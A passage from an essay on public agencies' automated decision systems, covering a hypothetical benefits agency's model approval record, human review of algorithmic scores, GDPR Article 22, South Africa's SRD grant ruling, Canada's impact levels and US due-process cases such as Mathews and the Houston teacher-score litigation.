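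The ruling gives one organisation access to one program, possibly on confidential terms, and does not oblige agencies to publish all their code. The facts also favoured Civio, because the state owned the copyright and the program controlled a social benefit. Code owned by a supplier would be a harder case. Civio (2025) welcomed the judgment as "a giant step towards algorithmic transparency", but other agencies have not automatically complied. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio is preparing new requests and mapping which agencies refuse to comply.

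The Supreme Court dismissed the exception for inspection work because the lower court had cited it without giving reasons, so it did not have to consider whether people would game a system once they knew how it worked. The gaming objection is weak for a program like BOSCO, since the law already sets out the criteria and anyone who meets them is entitled to the discount. It is stronger for software that selects claims for review. If the benefits agency published that a change of address adds two points to a claim's score, a dishonest claimant might delay reporting a move, but she could do little to change payroll records that come from her employer.

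M-25-21 tells agencies to release their custom-developed AI code as open source where practicable, unless this would create an identifiable risk, for example to their programmes or operations. An agency could apply such a broad exception to almost anything. The benefits agency would do better to publish the objective, the kinds of information it uses, the threshold and the reasons for it, and give the exact weights only to its auditor and any court that asks. A claimant would still be entitled to reasons for the decision in her own case.

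### A model approval record

Most of these choices fit on one page, which the accountable official can sign and publish before the system goes live. The page should include the options the agency rejected, because evidence of them is easy to lose. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* bases the record status of AI material partly on whether an agency relied on it in a decision. It also lets US agencies destroy some intermediary records once a later record exists, which could include tests of an objective that nobody adopted.

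The benefits agency's record might look like this:

| Entry | Claim review software, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The Act requires us to pay each claimant the right amount and lets us review any claim. |
| Objectives rejected | *Find the most overpaid claims.* In tests this found 2,000 of 4,000 overpaid claims but recovered only $680,000 of $3.6 million. *Recover the most overpaid money.* This recovered $1,840,000 but put people we had underpaid last in the queue. |
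| Objective chosen | Rank claims by the expected size of the error, whether we paid too much or too little. |
| Threshold | Review a claim if the expected error is at least $150, such as a 5% chance of a $3,000 error or a 75% chance of a $200 error. |
| Reason | The Act covers errors in both directions. We put the cost of one review, including the claimant's time and worry, at $150. |
| Action | An official opens the file. The software does not stop payments or demand money. |
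| Capacity | Staff can review 4,500 ranked claims and 500 random ones a year. If more claims reach the threshold, staff start with the largest expected errors, and we publish the number left over. |
| Known gaps | Past files tell us nothing about errors in claims that nobody reviewed. The random reviews will help us to estimate them. The ranking ignores hardship. |
| Responsible offices | Specifications: Claims Policy. Programming: IT. Audit: Inspector's Office, which reports to the board. |
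| Published | This record and yearly results. The auditor holds the exact weights. |
| New approval needed | If we change the objective, inputs, threshold or action, if a new version replaces more than 5% of the selected claims, or if more than 4,000 reviews in a year find no error. |
| Signatory | R. Okafor, Director of Benefits, who holds the power to review claims under the Act. 1 December 2026. |

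## Deciding what the output does in the procedure

Under the benefits agency's approval record, the only effect of a high score is that an official opens the claimant's file. Managers could attach a much stronger action to the same score without changing the model's weights. They also have to make sure that staff who are short of time still take the approved action.

### Five uses of one score

The main options range from using the output to set a case's place in a queue to using it as the final decision. Any of these uses can settle a case in practice, even if the agency regards the output as advice.

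| Use | What happens to a claim with a high score | How the output can settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising | The claim moves up the queue for review | Nobody reviews the claims at the bottom, including those of people the agency has underpaid |
| Informing | An official sees the score, or a summary of the file, before she decides | She reads only the summary |
| Proposing | The software drafts a result, such as "overpaid by $3,000", and an official accepts or rejects it | Accepting takes one click and rejecting takes an hour |
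| Suspending | The software stops payments until the claimant has answered questions | She misses her rent before anyone reads her answers |
| Deciding | The software sends a demand for repayment | The demand takes effect unless she challenges it |

Only the last of these looks like an automated decision, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the federal rules to any system that contributes to a decision about a person, even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary. Sorting applications by complexity is covered if the system worked out the criteria, but sorting them by age or province is not, provided that legislation sets those criteria and applying them takes no judgement. The guide also lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as a decision, so a Canadian agency could hardly argue that software that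 only picks files to investigate is outside the rules.

Suspending payments needs more caution than it might seem to, given that it is temporary. The agency can pay the arrears later, but it can't undo an eviction. Suspension also shifts the burden of proof from the agency to the claimant, who has to show that the claim is right, as Robodebt's targets had to. Automatic suspension therefore needs its own threshold.

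### How advice becomes the decision

Suppose the benefits agency uses the low threshold from the earlier comparison, which produces 8,000 flags a year, but its staff can do only 5,000 full reviews. If managers insist that an official look at every flag, she will have two and a half hours for a review that needs four. She will probably skip the slowest steps, such as phoning the employer or waiting for a payslip, and rely on the same records that produced the score. The skipped steps are the ones most likely to clear the claimant.

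Managers could instead give 5,000 flags a full review and accept the software's result for the other 3,000. If 60% of those flags are wrong, as in the whole group, 1,800 people with correct claims would receive a demand that no official had considered. The real number would probably be higher, because the agency would review the highest scores first. Raising the threshold, or closing the 3,000 files without action, would do much less harm.

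Officials also go along with software for reasons other than lack of time. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that this happened in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks who said little about the profile's quality may still have feared a supervisor's questions, or thought the computer was more objective than they were.

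A low override rate doesn't prove that officials are careless, since a very accurate system would need few corrections. The agency has to compare the rate with how often the system is wrong. If the benefits agency's officials cancelled one flag in a hundred, or 80 in all, at least 4,720 of the 4,800 people wrongly flagged would still face an unjustified demand. That rate would show that the review had failed, though even a 60% rate wouldn't show that officials had cancelled the right flags.

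### South Africa's relief grant

An agency can also openly make an output decisive by writing into its regulations that the output prevails over other evidence. South Africa did this with its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. The grant was R350 a month and is now R370 (about US$23).

Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, described how the social grant system worked after new regulations in April 2022. People could apply only online. Software then checked their bank accounts and several government databases for signs of income, and if the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals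 from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The checks can't explain the whole drop, because the regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

The legal scholar Gaffley explains that the bank check could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money that someone was holding for another person. The databases were also out of date, so they could show a job that had ended. By the time of the trial the income limit was R624 a month, so the software could put a woman with no income over the limit if her sister sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The two organisations that brought the case also complained that the software counted money twice when relatives passed it between their accounts.

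A caseworker could have settled such a case by asking what the R700 was for. The system couldn't ask, and on appeal the woman couldn't produce the pharmacy receipt. According to Roberts (2026), reporting on the case for the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, the applicants put the error rate of the database checks at 33% and the share of appeals that failed at 99%. These are one side's figures, but an appeal that rechecks the same data will tend to reach the same result.

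In January 2025 Twala ruled that the online-only procedure and the bank and database checks were unlawful. He also found that the barriers served another purpose, since the department and its agency had been "able to remain within budget by reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people", a passage quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026). Kelle Howson, a researcher at one of the organisations that sued, told the newspaper that the barriers came after the Treasury had fixed the grant's budget without basing it on an estimate of how many people were in need. If that is right, the bank check was useful to the government partly because it wrongly excluded people who qualified.

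The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the court had not yet ruled in late November, so Twala's findings may be overturned. The state argues that expanding the grant as he ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. But the state's lawyers had conceded before Twala that the appeal procedure allowed no further evidence. He thought a proper appeal would accept new evidence and decide the case afresh. An agency could adopt that rule at little cost compared with the grant.

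### When the law treats a decision as automated

Most data-protection laws have special rules for automated decisions, so it matters whether an official is involved enough in a decision to take it outside those rules. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or the law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A public body will normally have to rely on the last exception.

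The word "solely" seems to exempt an agency that has software produce a score and an official sign the letter. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The company told the applicant the score but not how it had weighed the facts, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have to explain the decision, and it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

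The ruling was about loans, but its reasoning applies equally to a central data office that scores claims for local officials who almost always follow the score. Splitting the work between two offices, or between an agency and a vendor, wouldn't take the scoring outside Article 22. The Court did not say how often a person must follow a score before she "draws strongly" on it. A score that only determines which file an official opens first probably affects the claimant too little to fall under Article 22.

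In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mills & Reeve. Uber has appealed. According to the law-news site National Law Review, 171 people had complained and no person had assessed the cases. In its view, routine approval of a system's recommendation is also unlikely to satisfy Article 22. The reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation.

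Regulators have tried to define real review. The Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025 asks reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, sets a stricter test. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. An agency could meet the Dutch standard by giving its reviewers good files and clear authority, but to meet the EDPS's definition it would need evidence that those reviewers improve its decisions.

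The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Agencies may now take significant decisions this way, with tighter limits if they use specially protected data, such as health information. They must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, and enable her to contest it and obtain human intervention. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, suggests that the duty to explain a system's logic clearly may discourage many authorities from automating significant decisions.

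The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging the matter to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. It also lets a minister specify in regulations what does or doesn't count. For the intelligence services, a different part of the Act treats a decision as fully automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, a decision would not be fully automated if an official could have rejected the result but never looked at it. Parliament used the stronger word "meaningful" for everyone else, so an opportunity to intervene should not be enough in a benefits office.

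These laws give agencies a reason to exaggerate what their officials do. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the British safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. An agency that adds a human reviewer therefore no longer has to offer them. If the reviewer is ineffective, nobody has examined the claimant's case properly, and she has no right to insist that someone does. She could argue that the review wasn't meaningful, but she would have to know how long it took and what the reviewer saw. The benefits agency can avoid the problem by giving every claimant the same four safeguards, however the decision was made.

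### Grading oversight by risk

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to determine whether a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns each system one of four impact levels. In its 2023 version, a system on Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. On Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the procedure, and a person must make the final decision.

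A department works out the impact level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about its precautions, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Level III begins at 51% of the maximum risk score.

Suppose a system scores 92 points for risk, or 54% of the maximum. That puts it on Level III, where an official must decide every case. If the department has also scored well on consultation, audit trails and other precautions, the risk score falls to about 78 points, or 46%. The system then drops to Level II, where no official has to decide any case. This may be reasonable if the precautions work, but the score shows only that they exist.

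The weighting is also questionable. The questions about the decision and its impact on people are worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total, while those about data alone are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum on decision and impact and zero on everything else would reach only Level II. No real system would score zero on the other 109 points, but the example shows that how much a decision can hurt someone does not determine the level by itself. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer.

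A graded rule is still better than a single requirement for every system, because it lets an agency concentrate its reviewers where mistakes do the most damage. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention* (2026) also calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the risk is high. An agency could keep Canada's four levels and also require an official to decide whenever an output would stop or reclaim someone's income, whatever the total score.

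The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record every time an official overrides the software and use these records to find and correct the software's faults. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring among the improvements.

The EU AI Act will add oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A system can be high-risk even if a person formally takes the final decision. According to National Law Review, the person responsible for oversight must be able to understand and critically assess the output, and to disregard, override or reverse it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. For stand-alone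 systems they now begin on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, an EU agency's main obligations on this point come from the GDPR and national law.

### What reviewers do with the advice

All these rules assume that a person who can reject bad advice will often do so. Researchers have tested this assumption with officials, judges and other professionals, with mixed results.

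Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and believed it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which counts against the common idea that officials defer to computers in particular. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

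In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) studied about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination appears only when someone compares many files, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time has little chance of noticing it. Managers therefore can't rely on reviewers to catch it.

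Evidence from real decisions is somewhat better. Allegheny County's child-welfare staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a family. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

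*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly varied whether a Wisconsin judge saw a risk recommendation before deciding on cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse. An agency therefore can't assume that a person and a system together will do better than either alone, and has to test the combination.

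Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, so the policies do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. A legislator who would never let software decide who loses a benefit may accept it once an official has to confirm each result. When a decision turns out to be wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame the official who approved it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval of both before using the system.

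One defence of human review is that a claimant can argue with a reviewer and hold her responsible, even if she doesn't make the results more accurate. But this is hardly true of a reviewer who has no time to read the file, so it only supports reviews that are done properly. Another defence is that reviews fail because they are poorly designed. The EDPS thinks the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how agencies set it up, and review worked in Allegheny, where staff had independent information. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* reports growing concern that oversight may not be enough, and emphasises clearly assigned roles and responsibilities.

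Green's proposal holds up against both replies because it only requires an agency to prove the assumptions behind them. Before launch, the benefits agency could mix 200 old files into the reviewers' ordinary work. Experienced staff would already have reviewed these files in full, and 100 of them would be correct claims that the software wrongly flagged. If reviewers cleared 85 of the 100, about 720 of the 4,800 people wrongly flagged each year would still receive a demand. Running the test with four hours per file and again with two and a half would show how much the shortage of time affects reviewers' accuracy. If the results were poor, managers would have to raise the threshold or choose a weaker action, and could not cite the review as a safeguard.

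### How much an official must ask

An official who relies on a score also has her own duties under ordinary administrative law. In England the main one comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council had decided to keep its selective grammar schools despite an approved plan to replace them. It had little time to choose pupils for the new school year, and teachers had threatened not to help. The minister considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the plan.

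The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Huq explains that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. An official who knows that a claim has a high score but hasn't tried to find out whether there is an innocent explanation has made a similar mistake.

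The duty isn't very demanding. Later courts have held that the authority itself decides what to investigate and how far. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries might have been sensible. But the Court of Appeal has also said that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that she has the relevant information.

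Huq argues that the duty should cover the software as well as the claimant's circumstances. An authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, because its decision may be irrational without that knowledge. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that the existing test is strict enough, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, since what a reasonable authority needs to know already depends on the circumstances. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source and quality of its key inputs.

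Huq's argument is about how the courts should apply *Tameside*, and Craig's doubts are reasonable given how rarely judges intervene. But the argument is strong in cases like the benefits agency's. An official who sends a demand because of a flag, without knowing that 60% of flags are wrong, lacks a fact that should affect almost every decision she makes, and it would be hard to call that fact merely desirable.

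The official can't be expected to test the model herself, and that duty belongs to the agency as a whole. The agency can investigate each version of the system once and give every reviewer the results. Next to each flag, the screen could show the share of similar flags that turned out to be wrong, the entries in the file that raised the score, and the kinds of evidence the software never received, such as payslips and the claimant's own explanation. The official would then know which documents to request before signing.

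## Giving reasons and defending the choices in court

An official who reviews a claim properly can still get it wrong, and the claimant may be the only person who knows. She can correct the mistake only if the agency tells her what it relied on. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that software was undermining this part of American administrative law. Benefits systems in California and Texas had cut people off without prior notice. The systems in Texas and Colorado kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result, so staff could not fully explain a decision.

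Citron wrote that a proper notice tells the person what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it reaches its decision. In *Cosby v. Ward* (1988), a federal appeals court found computer-generated notices inadequate for not telling claimants that they had broken a rule of thumb. Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail recording the facts it used, the rule it applied at each step and the staff who entered or assessed the facts. She thought the law should require this, because a contractor trying to save money would leave it out.

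### What to tell the claimant

To challenge an automated decision, a person needs to know the facts the agency used, the rule or weighting it applied to them, and who chose that rule and why. The facts alone may not reveal an error. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a woman who had worked for half the year could confirm that her annual income was A$26,000 and still not see why her debt was wrong. She needed to know that the department had divided her income evenly across 26 fortnights. If she also knew which officials had chosen that method and why, she could dispute the method as well as her own debt.

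Suppose an official at the hypothetical benefits agency has reviewed a claim and found an overpayment. The letter could say:

"We think we overpaid you $3,000 from March to August. A payroll record from Hill Street Bakery shows wages of $1,000 a month that your claim did not mention. The Act reduces your benefit by 50 cents for each dollar you earn. Our software selected your claim because of the payroll record, and J. Lind, an official, then read your file and made this decision. R. Okafor, Director of Benefits, approved the way we select claims, and the reasons are on our website. If you did not earn these wages, or earned them in other months, tell us by 15 April. We will not collect any money until an official has considered your answer."

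European data-protection law requires something similar for fully automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The GDPR entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved. In its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

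An explanation of an automated decision must be concise and intelligible, so a company or agency can't just hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, according to the legal news site Mondaq. It adds that if the company told the customer one result but its profiling had produced another, the company must explain how it arrived at the actual one. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it may be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

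An agency can find out which facts affected a decision, even if nobody can interpret the model, by changing one fact at a time and running the case again. In the earlier example of a retrained model, a payroll mismatch and a change of address together raised a woman's score to 17, two points above the threshold. She would have scored seven without the mismatch and ten without the move, so she would have avoided the review in either case. If the agency mentioned only the payroll record, its explanation would be true but would conceal that moving house had counted against her. The agency should list every fact that would have changed the result if it alone had been different.

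Language models pose a different problem. They readily write reasons for their answers, but the Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* points out that the reason a model gives may not be the one that produced the answer. It compares this with pretext, where an official states one reason and acts on another. The agency can check by removing the fact the model cited and running the case again several times. If the answer stays the same, the agency can't honestly tell the claimant that this fact decided her case.

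### A hearing that can find the mistake

Good notice is of little use if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. Courts disqualify officers who have a personal or financial connection with a case, but not those who trust software too much. Citron proposed training officers to expect errors and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on a system's output. The experiments with Dutch civil servants suggest that officials trust algorithms no more than human experts, so the bias toward software may be weaker than Citron feared. Written explanations are still worthwhile because they let a court see whether the officer compared the output with anything else.

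A hearing also can't recover information that the system never stored. Citron describes benefits workers who heard a claimant's account and typed in their conclusions. The software kept neither her words nor the name of the person who had interpreted them. If a screen offers a fixed list of answers, a claimant whose situation isn't on it has to guess which one comes closest, and nobody can tell afterwards that she guessed. Saving a free-text answer in the file would prevent some of this loss.

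Some mistakes are in the code itself. Citron reports that Colorado's software seems to have held breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that the law did not allow. A patient who lost her health cover could show that her details were correct, but would probably need an expert to prove that the program had applied an illegal rule. Whether American law entitles her to that expert depends on a balancing test that the Supreme Court adopted in 1976.

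### Error rates and the Mathews test

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits after a review of documents, without a prior hearing. It told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest (and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including cost.

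Coglianese and Lehr apply the test to fully automated decisions. Automating a decision doesn't change how much a benefit matters to the person who receives it. Skipping hearings in a very large programme could save a lot of money, which favours automation. The outcome will therefore usually depend on the risk of error. Coglianese and Lehr expect that many automated decisions could pass, but they accept that *Goldberg* may still rule them out for state welfare benefits. An American welfare office might therefore have to hear a claimant in person before it stopped her payments, however accurate its software was.

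Coglianese and Lehr collected the error rates that judges have discussed under this test:

| Error rate | What judges made of it |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | Acceptable |
| 3.3% (*Mathews*) | Acceptable; a prior hearing would add little |
| 4.4% | Acceptable, although the private interests were significant |
| 11.67% | A high risk, according to a dissenting judge |
| 18.96% | A slight risk |
| 30% | A very high rate, according to a dissenting judge |
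| 50% and 51.6% | A substantial risk |
| 74.6% | Unacceptably high |

Judges have accepted rates below 5% and objected to rates of 50% or more. Between those levels, judges don't consistently object more to higher rates, partly because two of the opinions come from dissents.

An agency can't simply look up its model's error rate in this table, because the 3.3% in *Mathews* is a reversal rate, which measures how often decisions were overturned on appeal. It leaves out people who were wrongly refused but never appealed, and people who got a decision changed without an appeal by sending in new evidence. Developers calculate a model's test error by comparing its predictions with known outcomes in files they kept out of its training, so test error includes mistakes that nobody complained about. A model could therefore look worse than the procedure it replaced even if it made fewer mistakes.

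It could also look much better than it is. Suppose the benefits agency automatically demanded repayment from everyone above the high threshold from the earlier comparison. The software would send 2,960 demands, 960 of them to people with correct claims, and would miss 2,000 of the 4,000 overpaid claims. Suppose also that 100 of the wrongly charged people appealed, 90 of them won, and nobody else appealed.

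| What the agency counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, out of all claims | (2,000 + 960) ÷ 100,000 | 3% |
| Reversed demands, out of all demands | 90 ÷ 2,960 | 3% |
| Wrong demands, out of all demands | 960 ÷ 2,960 | 32% |
| Reversed demands, out of all appeals | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |

The relevant error rate under *Mathews* is 32%, the share of the agency's demands that were wrong, because the test concerns the risk of wrongly taking something from a person. The agency could still truthfully report a rate lower than the one in *Mathews* in two ways. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that courts would presumably accept an algorithm with an error rate below 5%, but that can't be right for the rate across all claims, since software that never flagged anybody would have an error rate of only 4%.

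Coglianese and Lehr also propose a delay between the prediction and the action, so that people can ask for a hearing and the agency can collect data on reversals. The delay would protect those who respond, but the data would still miss everyone who doesn't. In Michigan's MiDAS system, most fraud findings were made because people didn't respond. The agency would learn more if staff fully reviewed 200 randomly chosen demands before sending them. In this example, they would find that about 65 were wrong.

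### The cost of an expert

Citron objects that a judge applying *Mathews* to a single case counts the whole cost of an expert but only a small fraction of the benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to find out why the software misread a claimant's wages, and she is disputing $3,000. A judge who weighed only her case would refuse to require the expert. But if the same fault costs 100 people $3,000 each every year, correcting it once would save them $300,000 a year.

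Hearings conducted by people must be paid for in every case, while examining software once can prevent errors in many later cases. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), nine students who faced temporary suspension from school wanted full hearings. The Supreme Court refused, since schools would have had to pay for the same procedure at every later suspension. Citron therefore wanted judges to compare the cost of examining software with the errors avoided in all future cases.

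A weakness of the proposal is that the expert may find nothing, and the next claimant may ask for another expert. An agency can avoid repeated investigations by paying for one investigation and giving the results to everyone who has a hearing. Coglianese and Lehr propose something similar, because few claimants, lawyers or hearing officers could examine a learned system themselves. They suggest a body of independent statistical experts, or an expert review of the system during rulemaking. With either, judges deciding a dispute over one person's benefits would also not have to guess how many others the same fault affects.

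An agency might reply that a programming mistake is an accident, and that compensation afterwards is enough. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), after prison guards lost materials a prisoner had ordered by post, because the prison could not have foreseen the loss and so could not have held a hearing first. Citron answers that agencies know that software has faults. Since they control the system, they can offer a hearing before it takes anything away.

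### Secret scores in Houston

The leading American case on a score that nobody could check came from Houston, where from 2011 the school district rated many of its teachers partly with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average, and the district sorted the results into five grades. It aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers and their union sued. SAS withheld its formulas and code as trade secrets, even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. An expert for the teachers got much more access than any teacher had and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

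The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) relied on a case about two air traffic controllers whom the aviation authority had dismissed for drug use after laboratory tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court held that due process entitled them to a retest. Judge Stephen Smith thought the teachers' position was in one respect worse, because laboratories all over the country can test for cocaine, but only SAS could calculate its score.

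The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly. It explained that changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that no teacher could verify her score without the data behind all the other scores. A benefits agency can avoid this problem by choosing a design that lets staff correct one claim without recalculating the rest.

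Smith wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the agency's policy, and he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. His ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district settled in October 2017, before a trial took place. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them.

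In the same month as the Houston ruling on a hidden score, a Dutch court ruled on hidden choices. An environmental foundation had challenged decisions by the province of Noord-Brabant that relied on a national nitrogen programme and its software, AERIUS, which calculates how much nitrogen reaches protected nature areas. *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), from the administrative law division (Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak) of the Dutch Council of State, required the authorities to disclose the choices, data and assumptions in the programme and in AERIUS. Lawyers at first paid little attention to what the ruling required of the software, according to Benhadi's *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (2019).

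Assumptions can decide such a case. If software assumed that a filter removed 80% of a farm's ammonia, neighbours could dispute that figure only if they knew about it. Publishing the assumptions once also helps every later objector, which addresses Citron's worry about the cost of examining a system case by case. But most claimants can't use a file of assumptions, just as they can't use a formula. An agency therefore needs to give the person affected a short explanation and give her lawyer or expert a complete one.

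### Can a court review the objective?

In Houston, Smith separated two meanings of accuracy. The first was whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method and with the right data, and due process protected the teachers' ability to check that. The second was whether the score measured good teaching, and the teachers lost on this question. They had to show that the scores had no rational relationship to the aim of employing effective teachers, but their own expert conceded that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". In a similar case, a judge in Tennessee gave examples of measures that would fail this test, such as rating the state's teachers by test results in Arizona or by how well Nashville's baseball team had played.

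A constitutional challenge will rarely defeat a system's objective, but a challenge based on a statute can go further. Under the *State Farm* test, a court can strike down a decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that an agency must disclose the system's objective function, optimisation method and inputs. They cite a 1981 ruling, *Sierra Club v. Costle*, which accepted computer models as long as "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer". A contractor might be able to keep its optimisation method secret, but not the objective.

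Coglianese and Lehr expect agencies to win most of these cases because courts defer to technical expertise. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that the long-term storage of radioactive waste would not affect the environment. The Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

This is a good reason to defer to an agency's estimate of which claims contain errors, but a poor reason to defer to its choice between finding the most overpaid claims, recovering the most money and including people it has underpaid. That choice depends on the statute's purpose. Since *Loper Bright*, judges interpret the statute for themselves, though they must respect any discretion it gives the agency. Citron had already argued that courts should not defer at all to policy that programmers introduce into code,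 because nobody gave programmers the power to make policy and they rarely leave an explanation that might persuade a judge.

The agency also has to write down its reasons before anyone sues. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges a decision by the grounds in the record, not by explanations that officials come up with later. If managers wait until after a lawsuit to ask the programmers why they spread earnings evenly, the court won't accept the answer as a justification, even if it is sensible. The court would consider the model approval record that the benefits agency published before launch, which includes the objectives it rejected.

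Caputo would expand the record with the dossier on each AI system. Besides test results and versions, it would state:

- where the training data came from and what is missing from them
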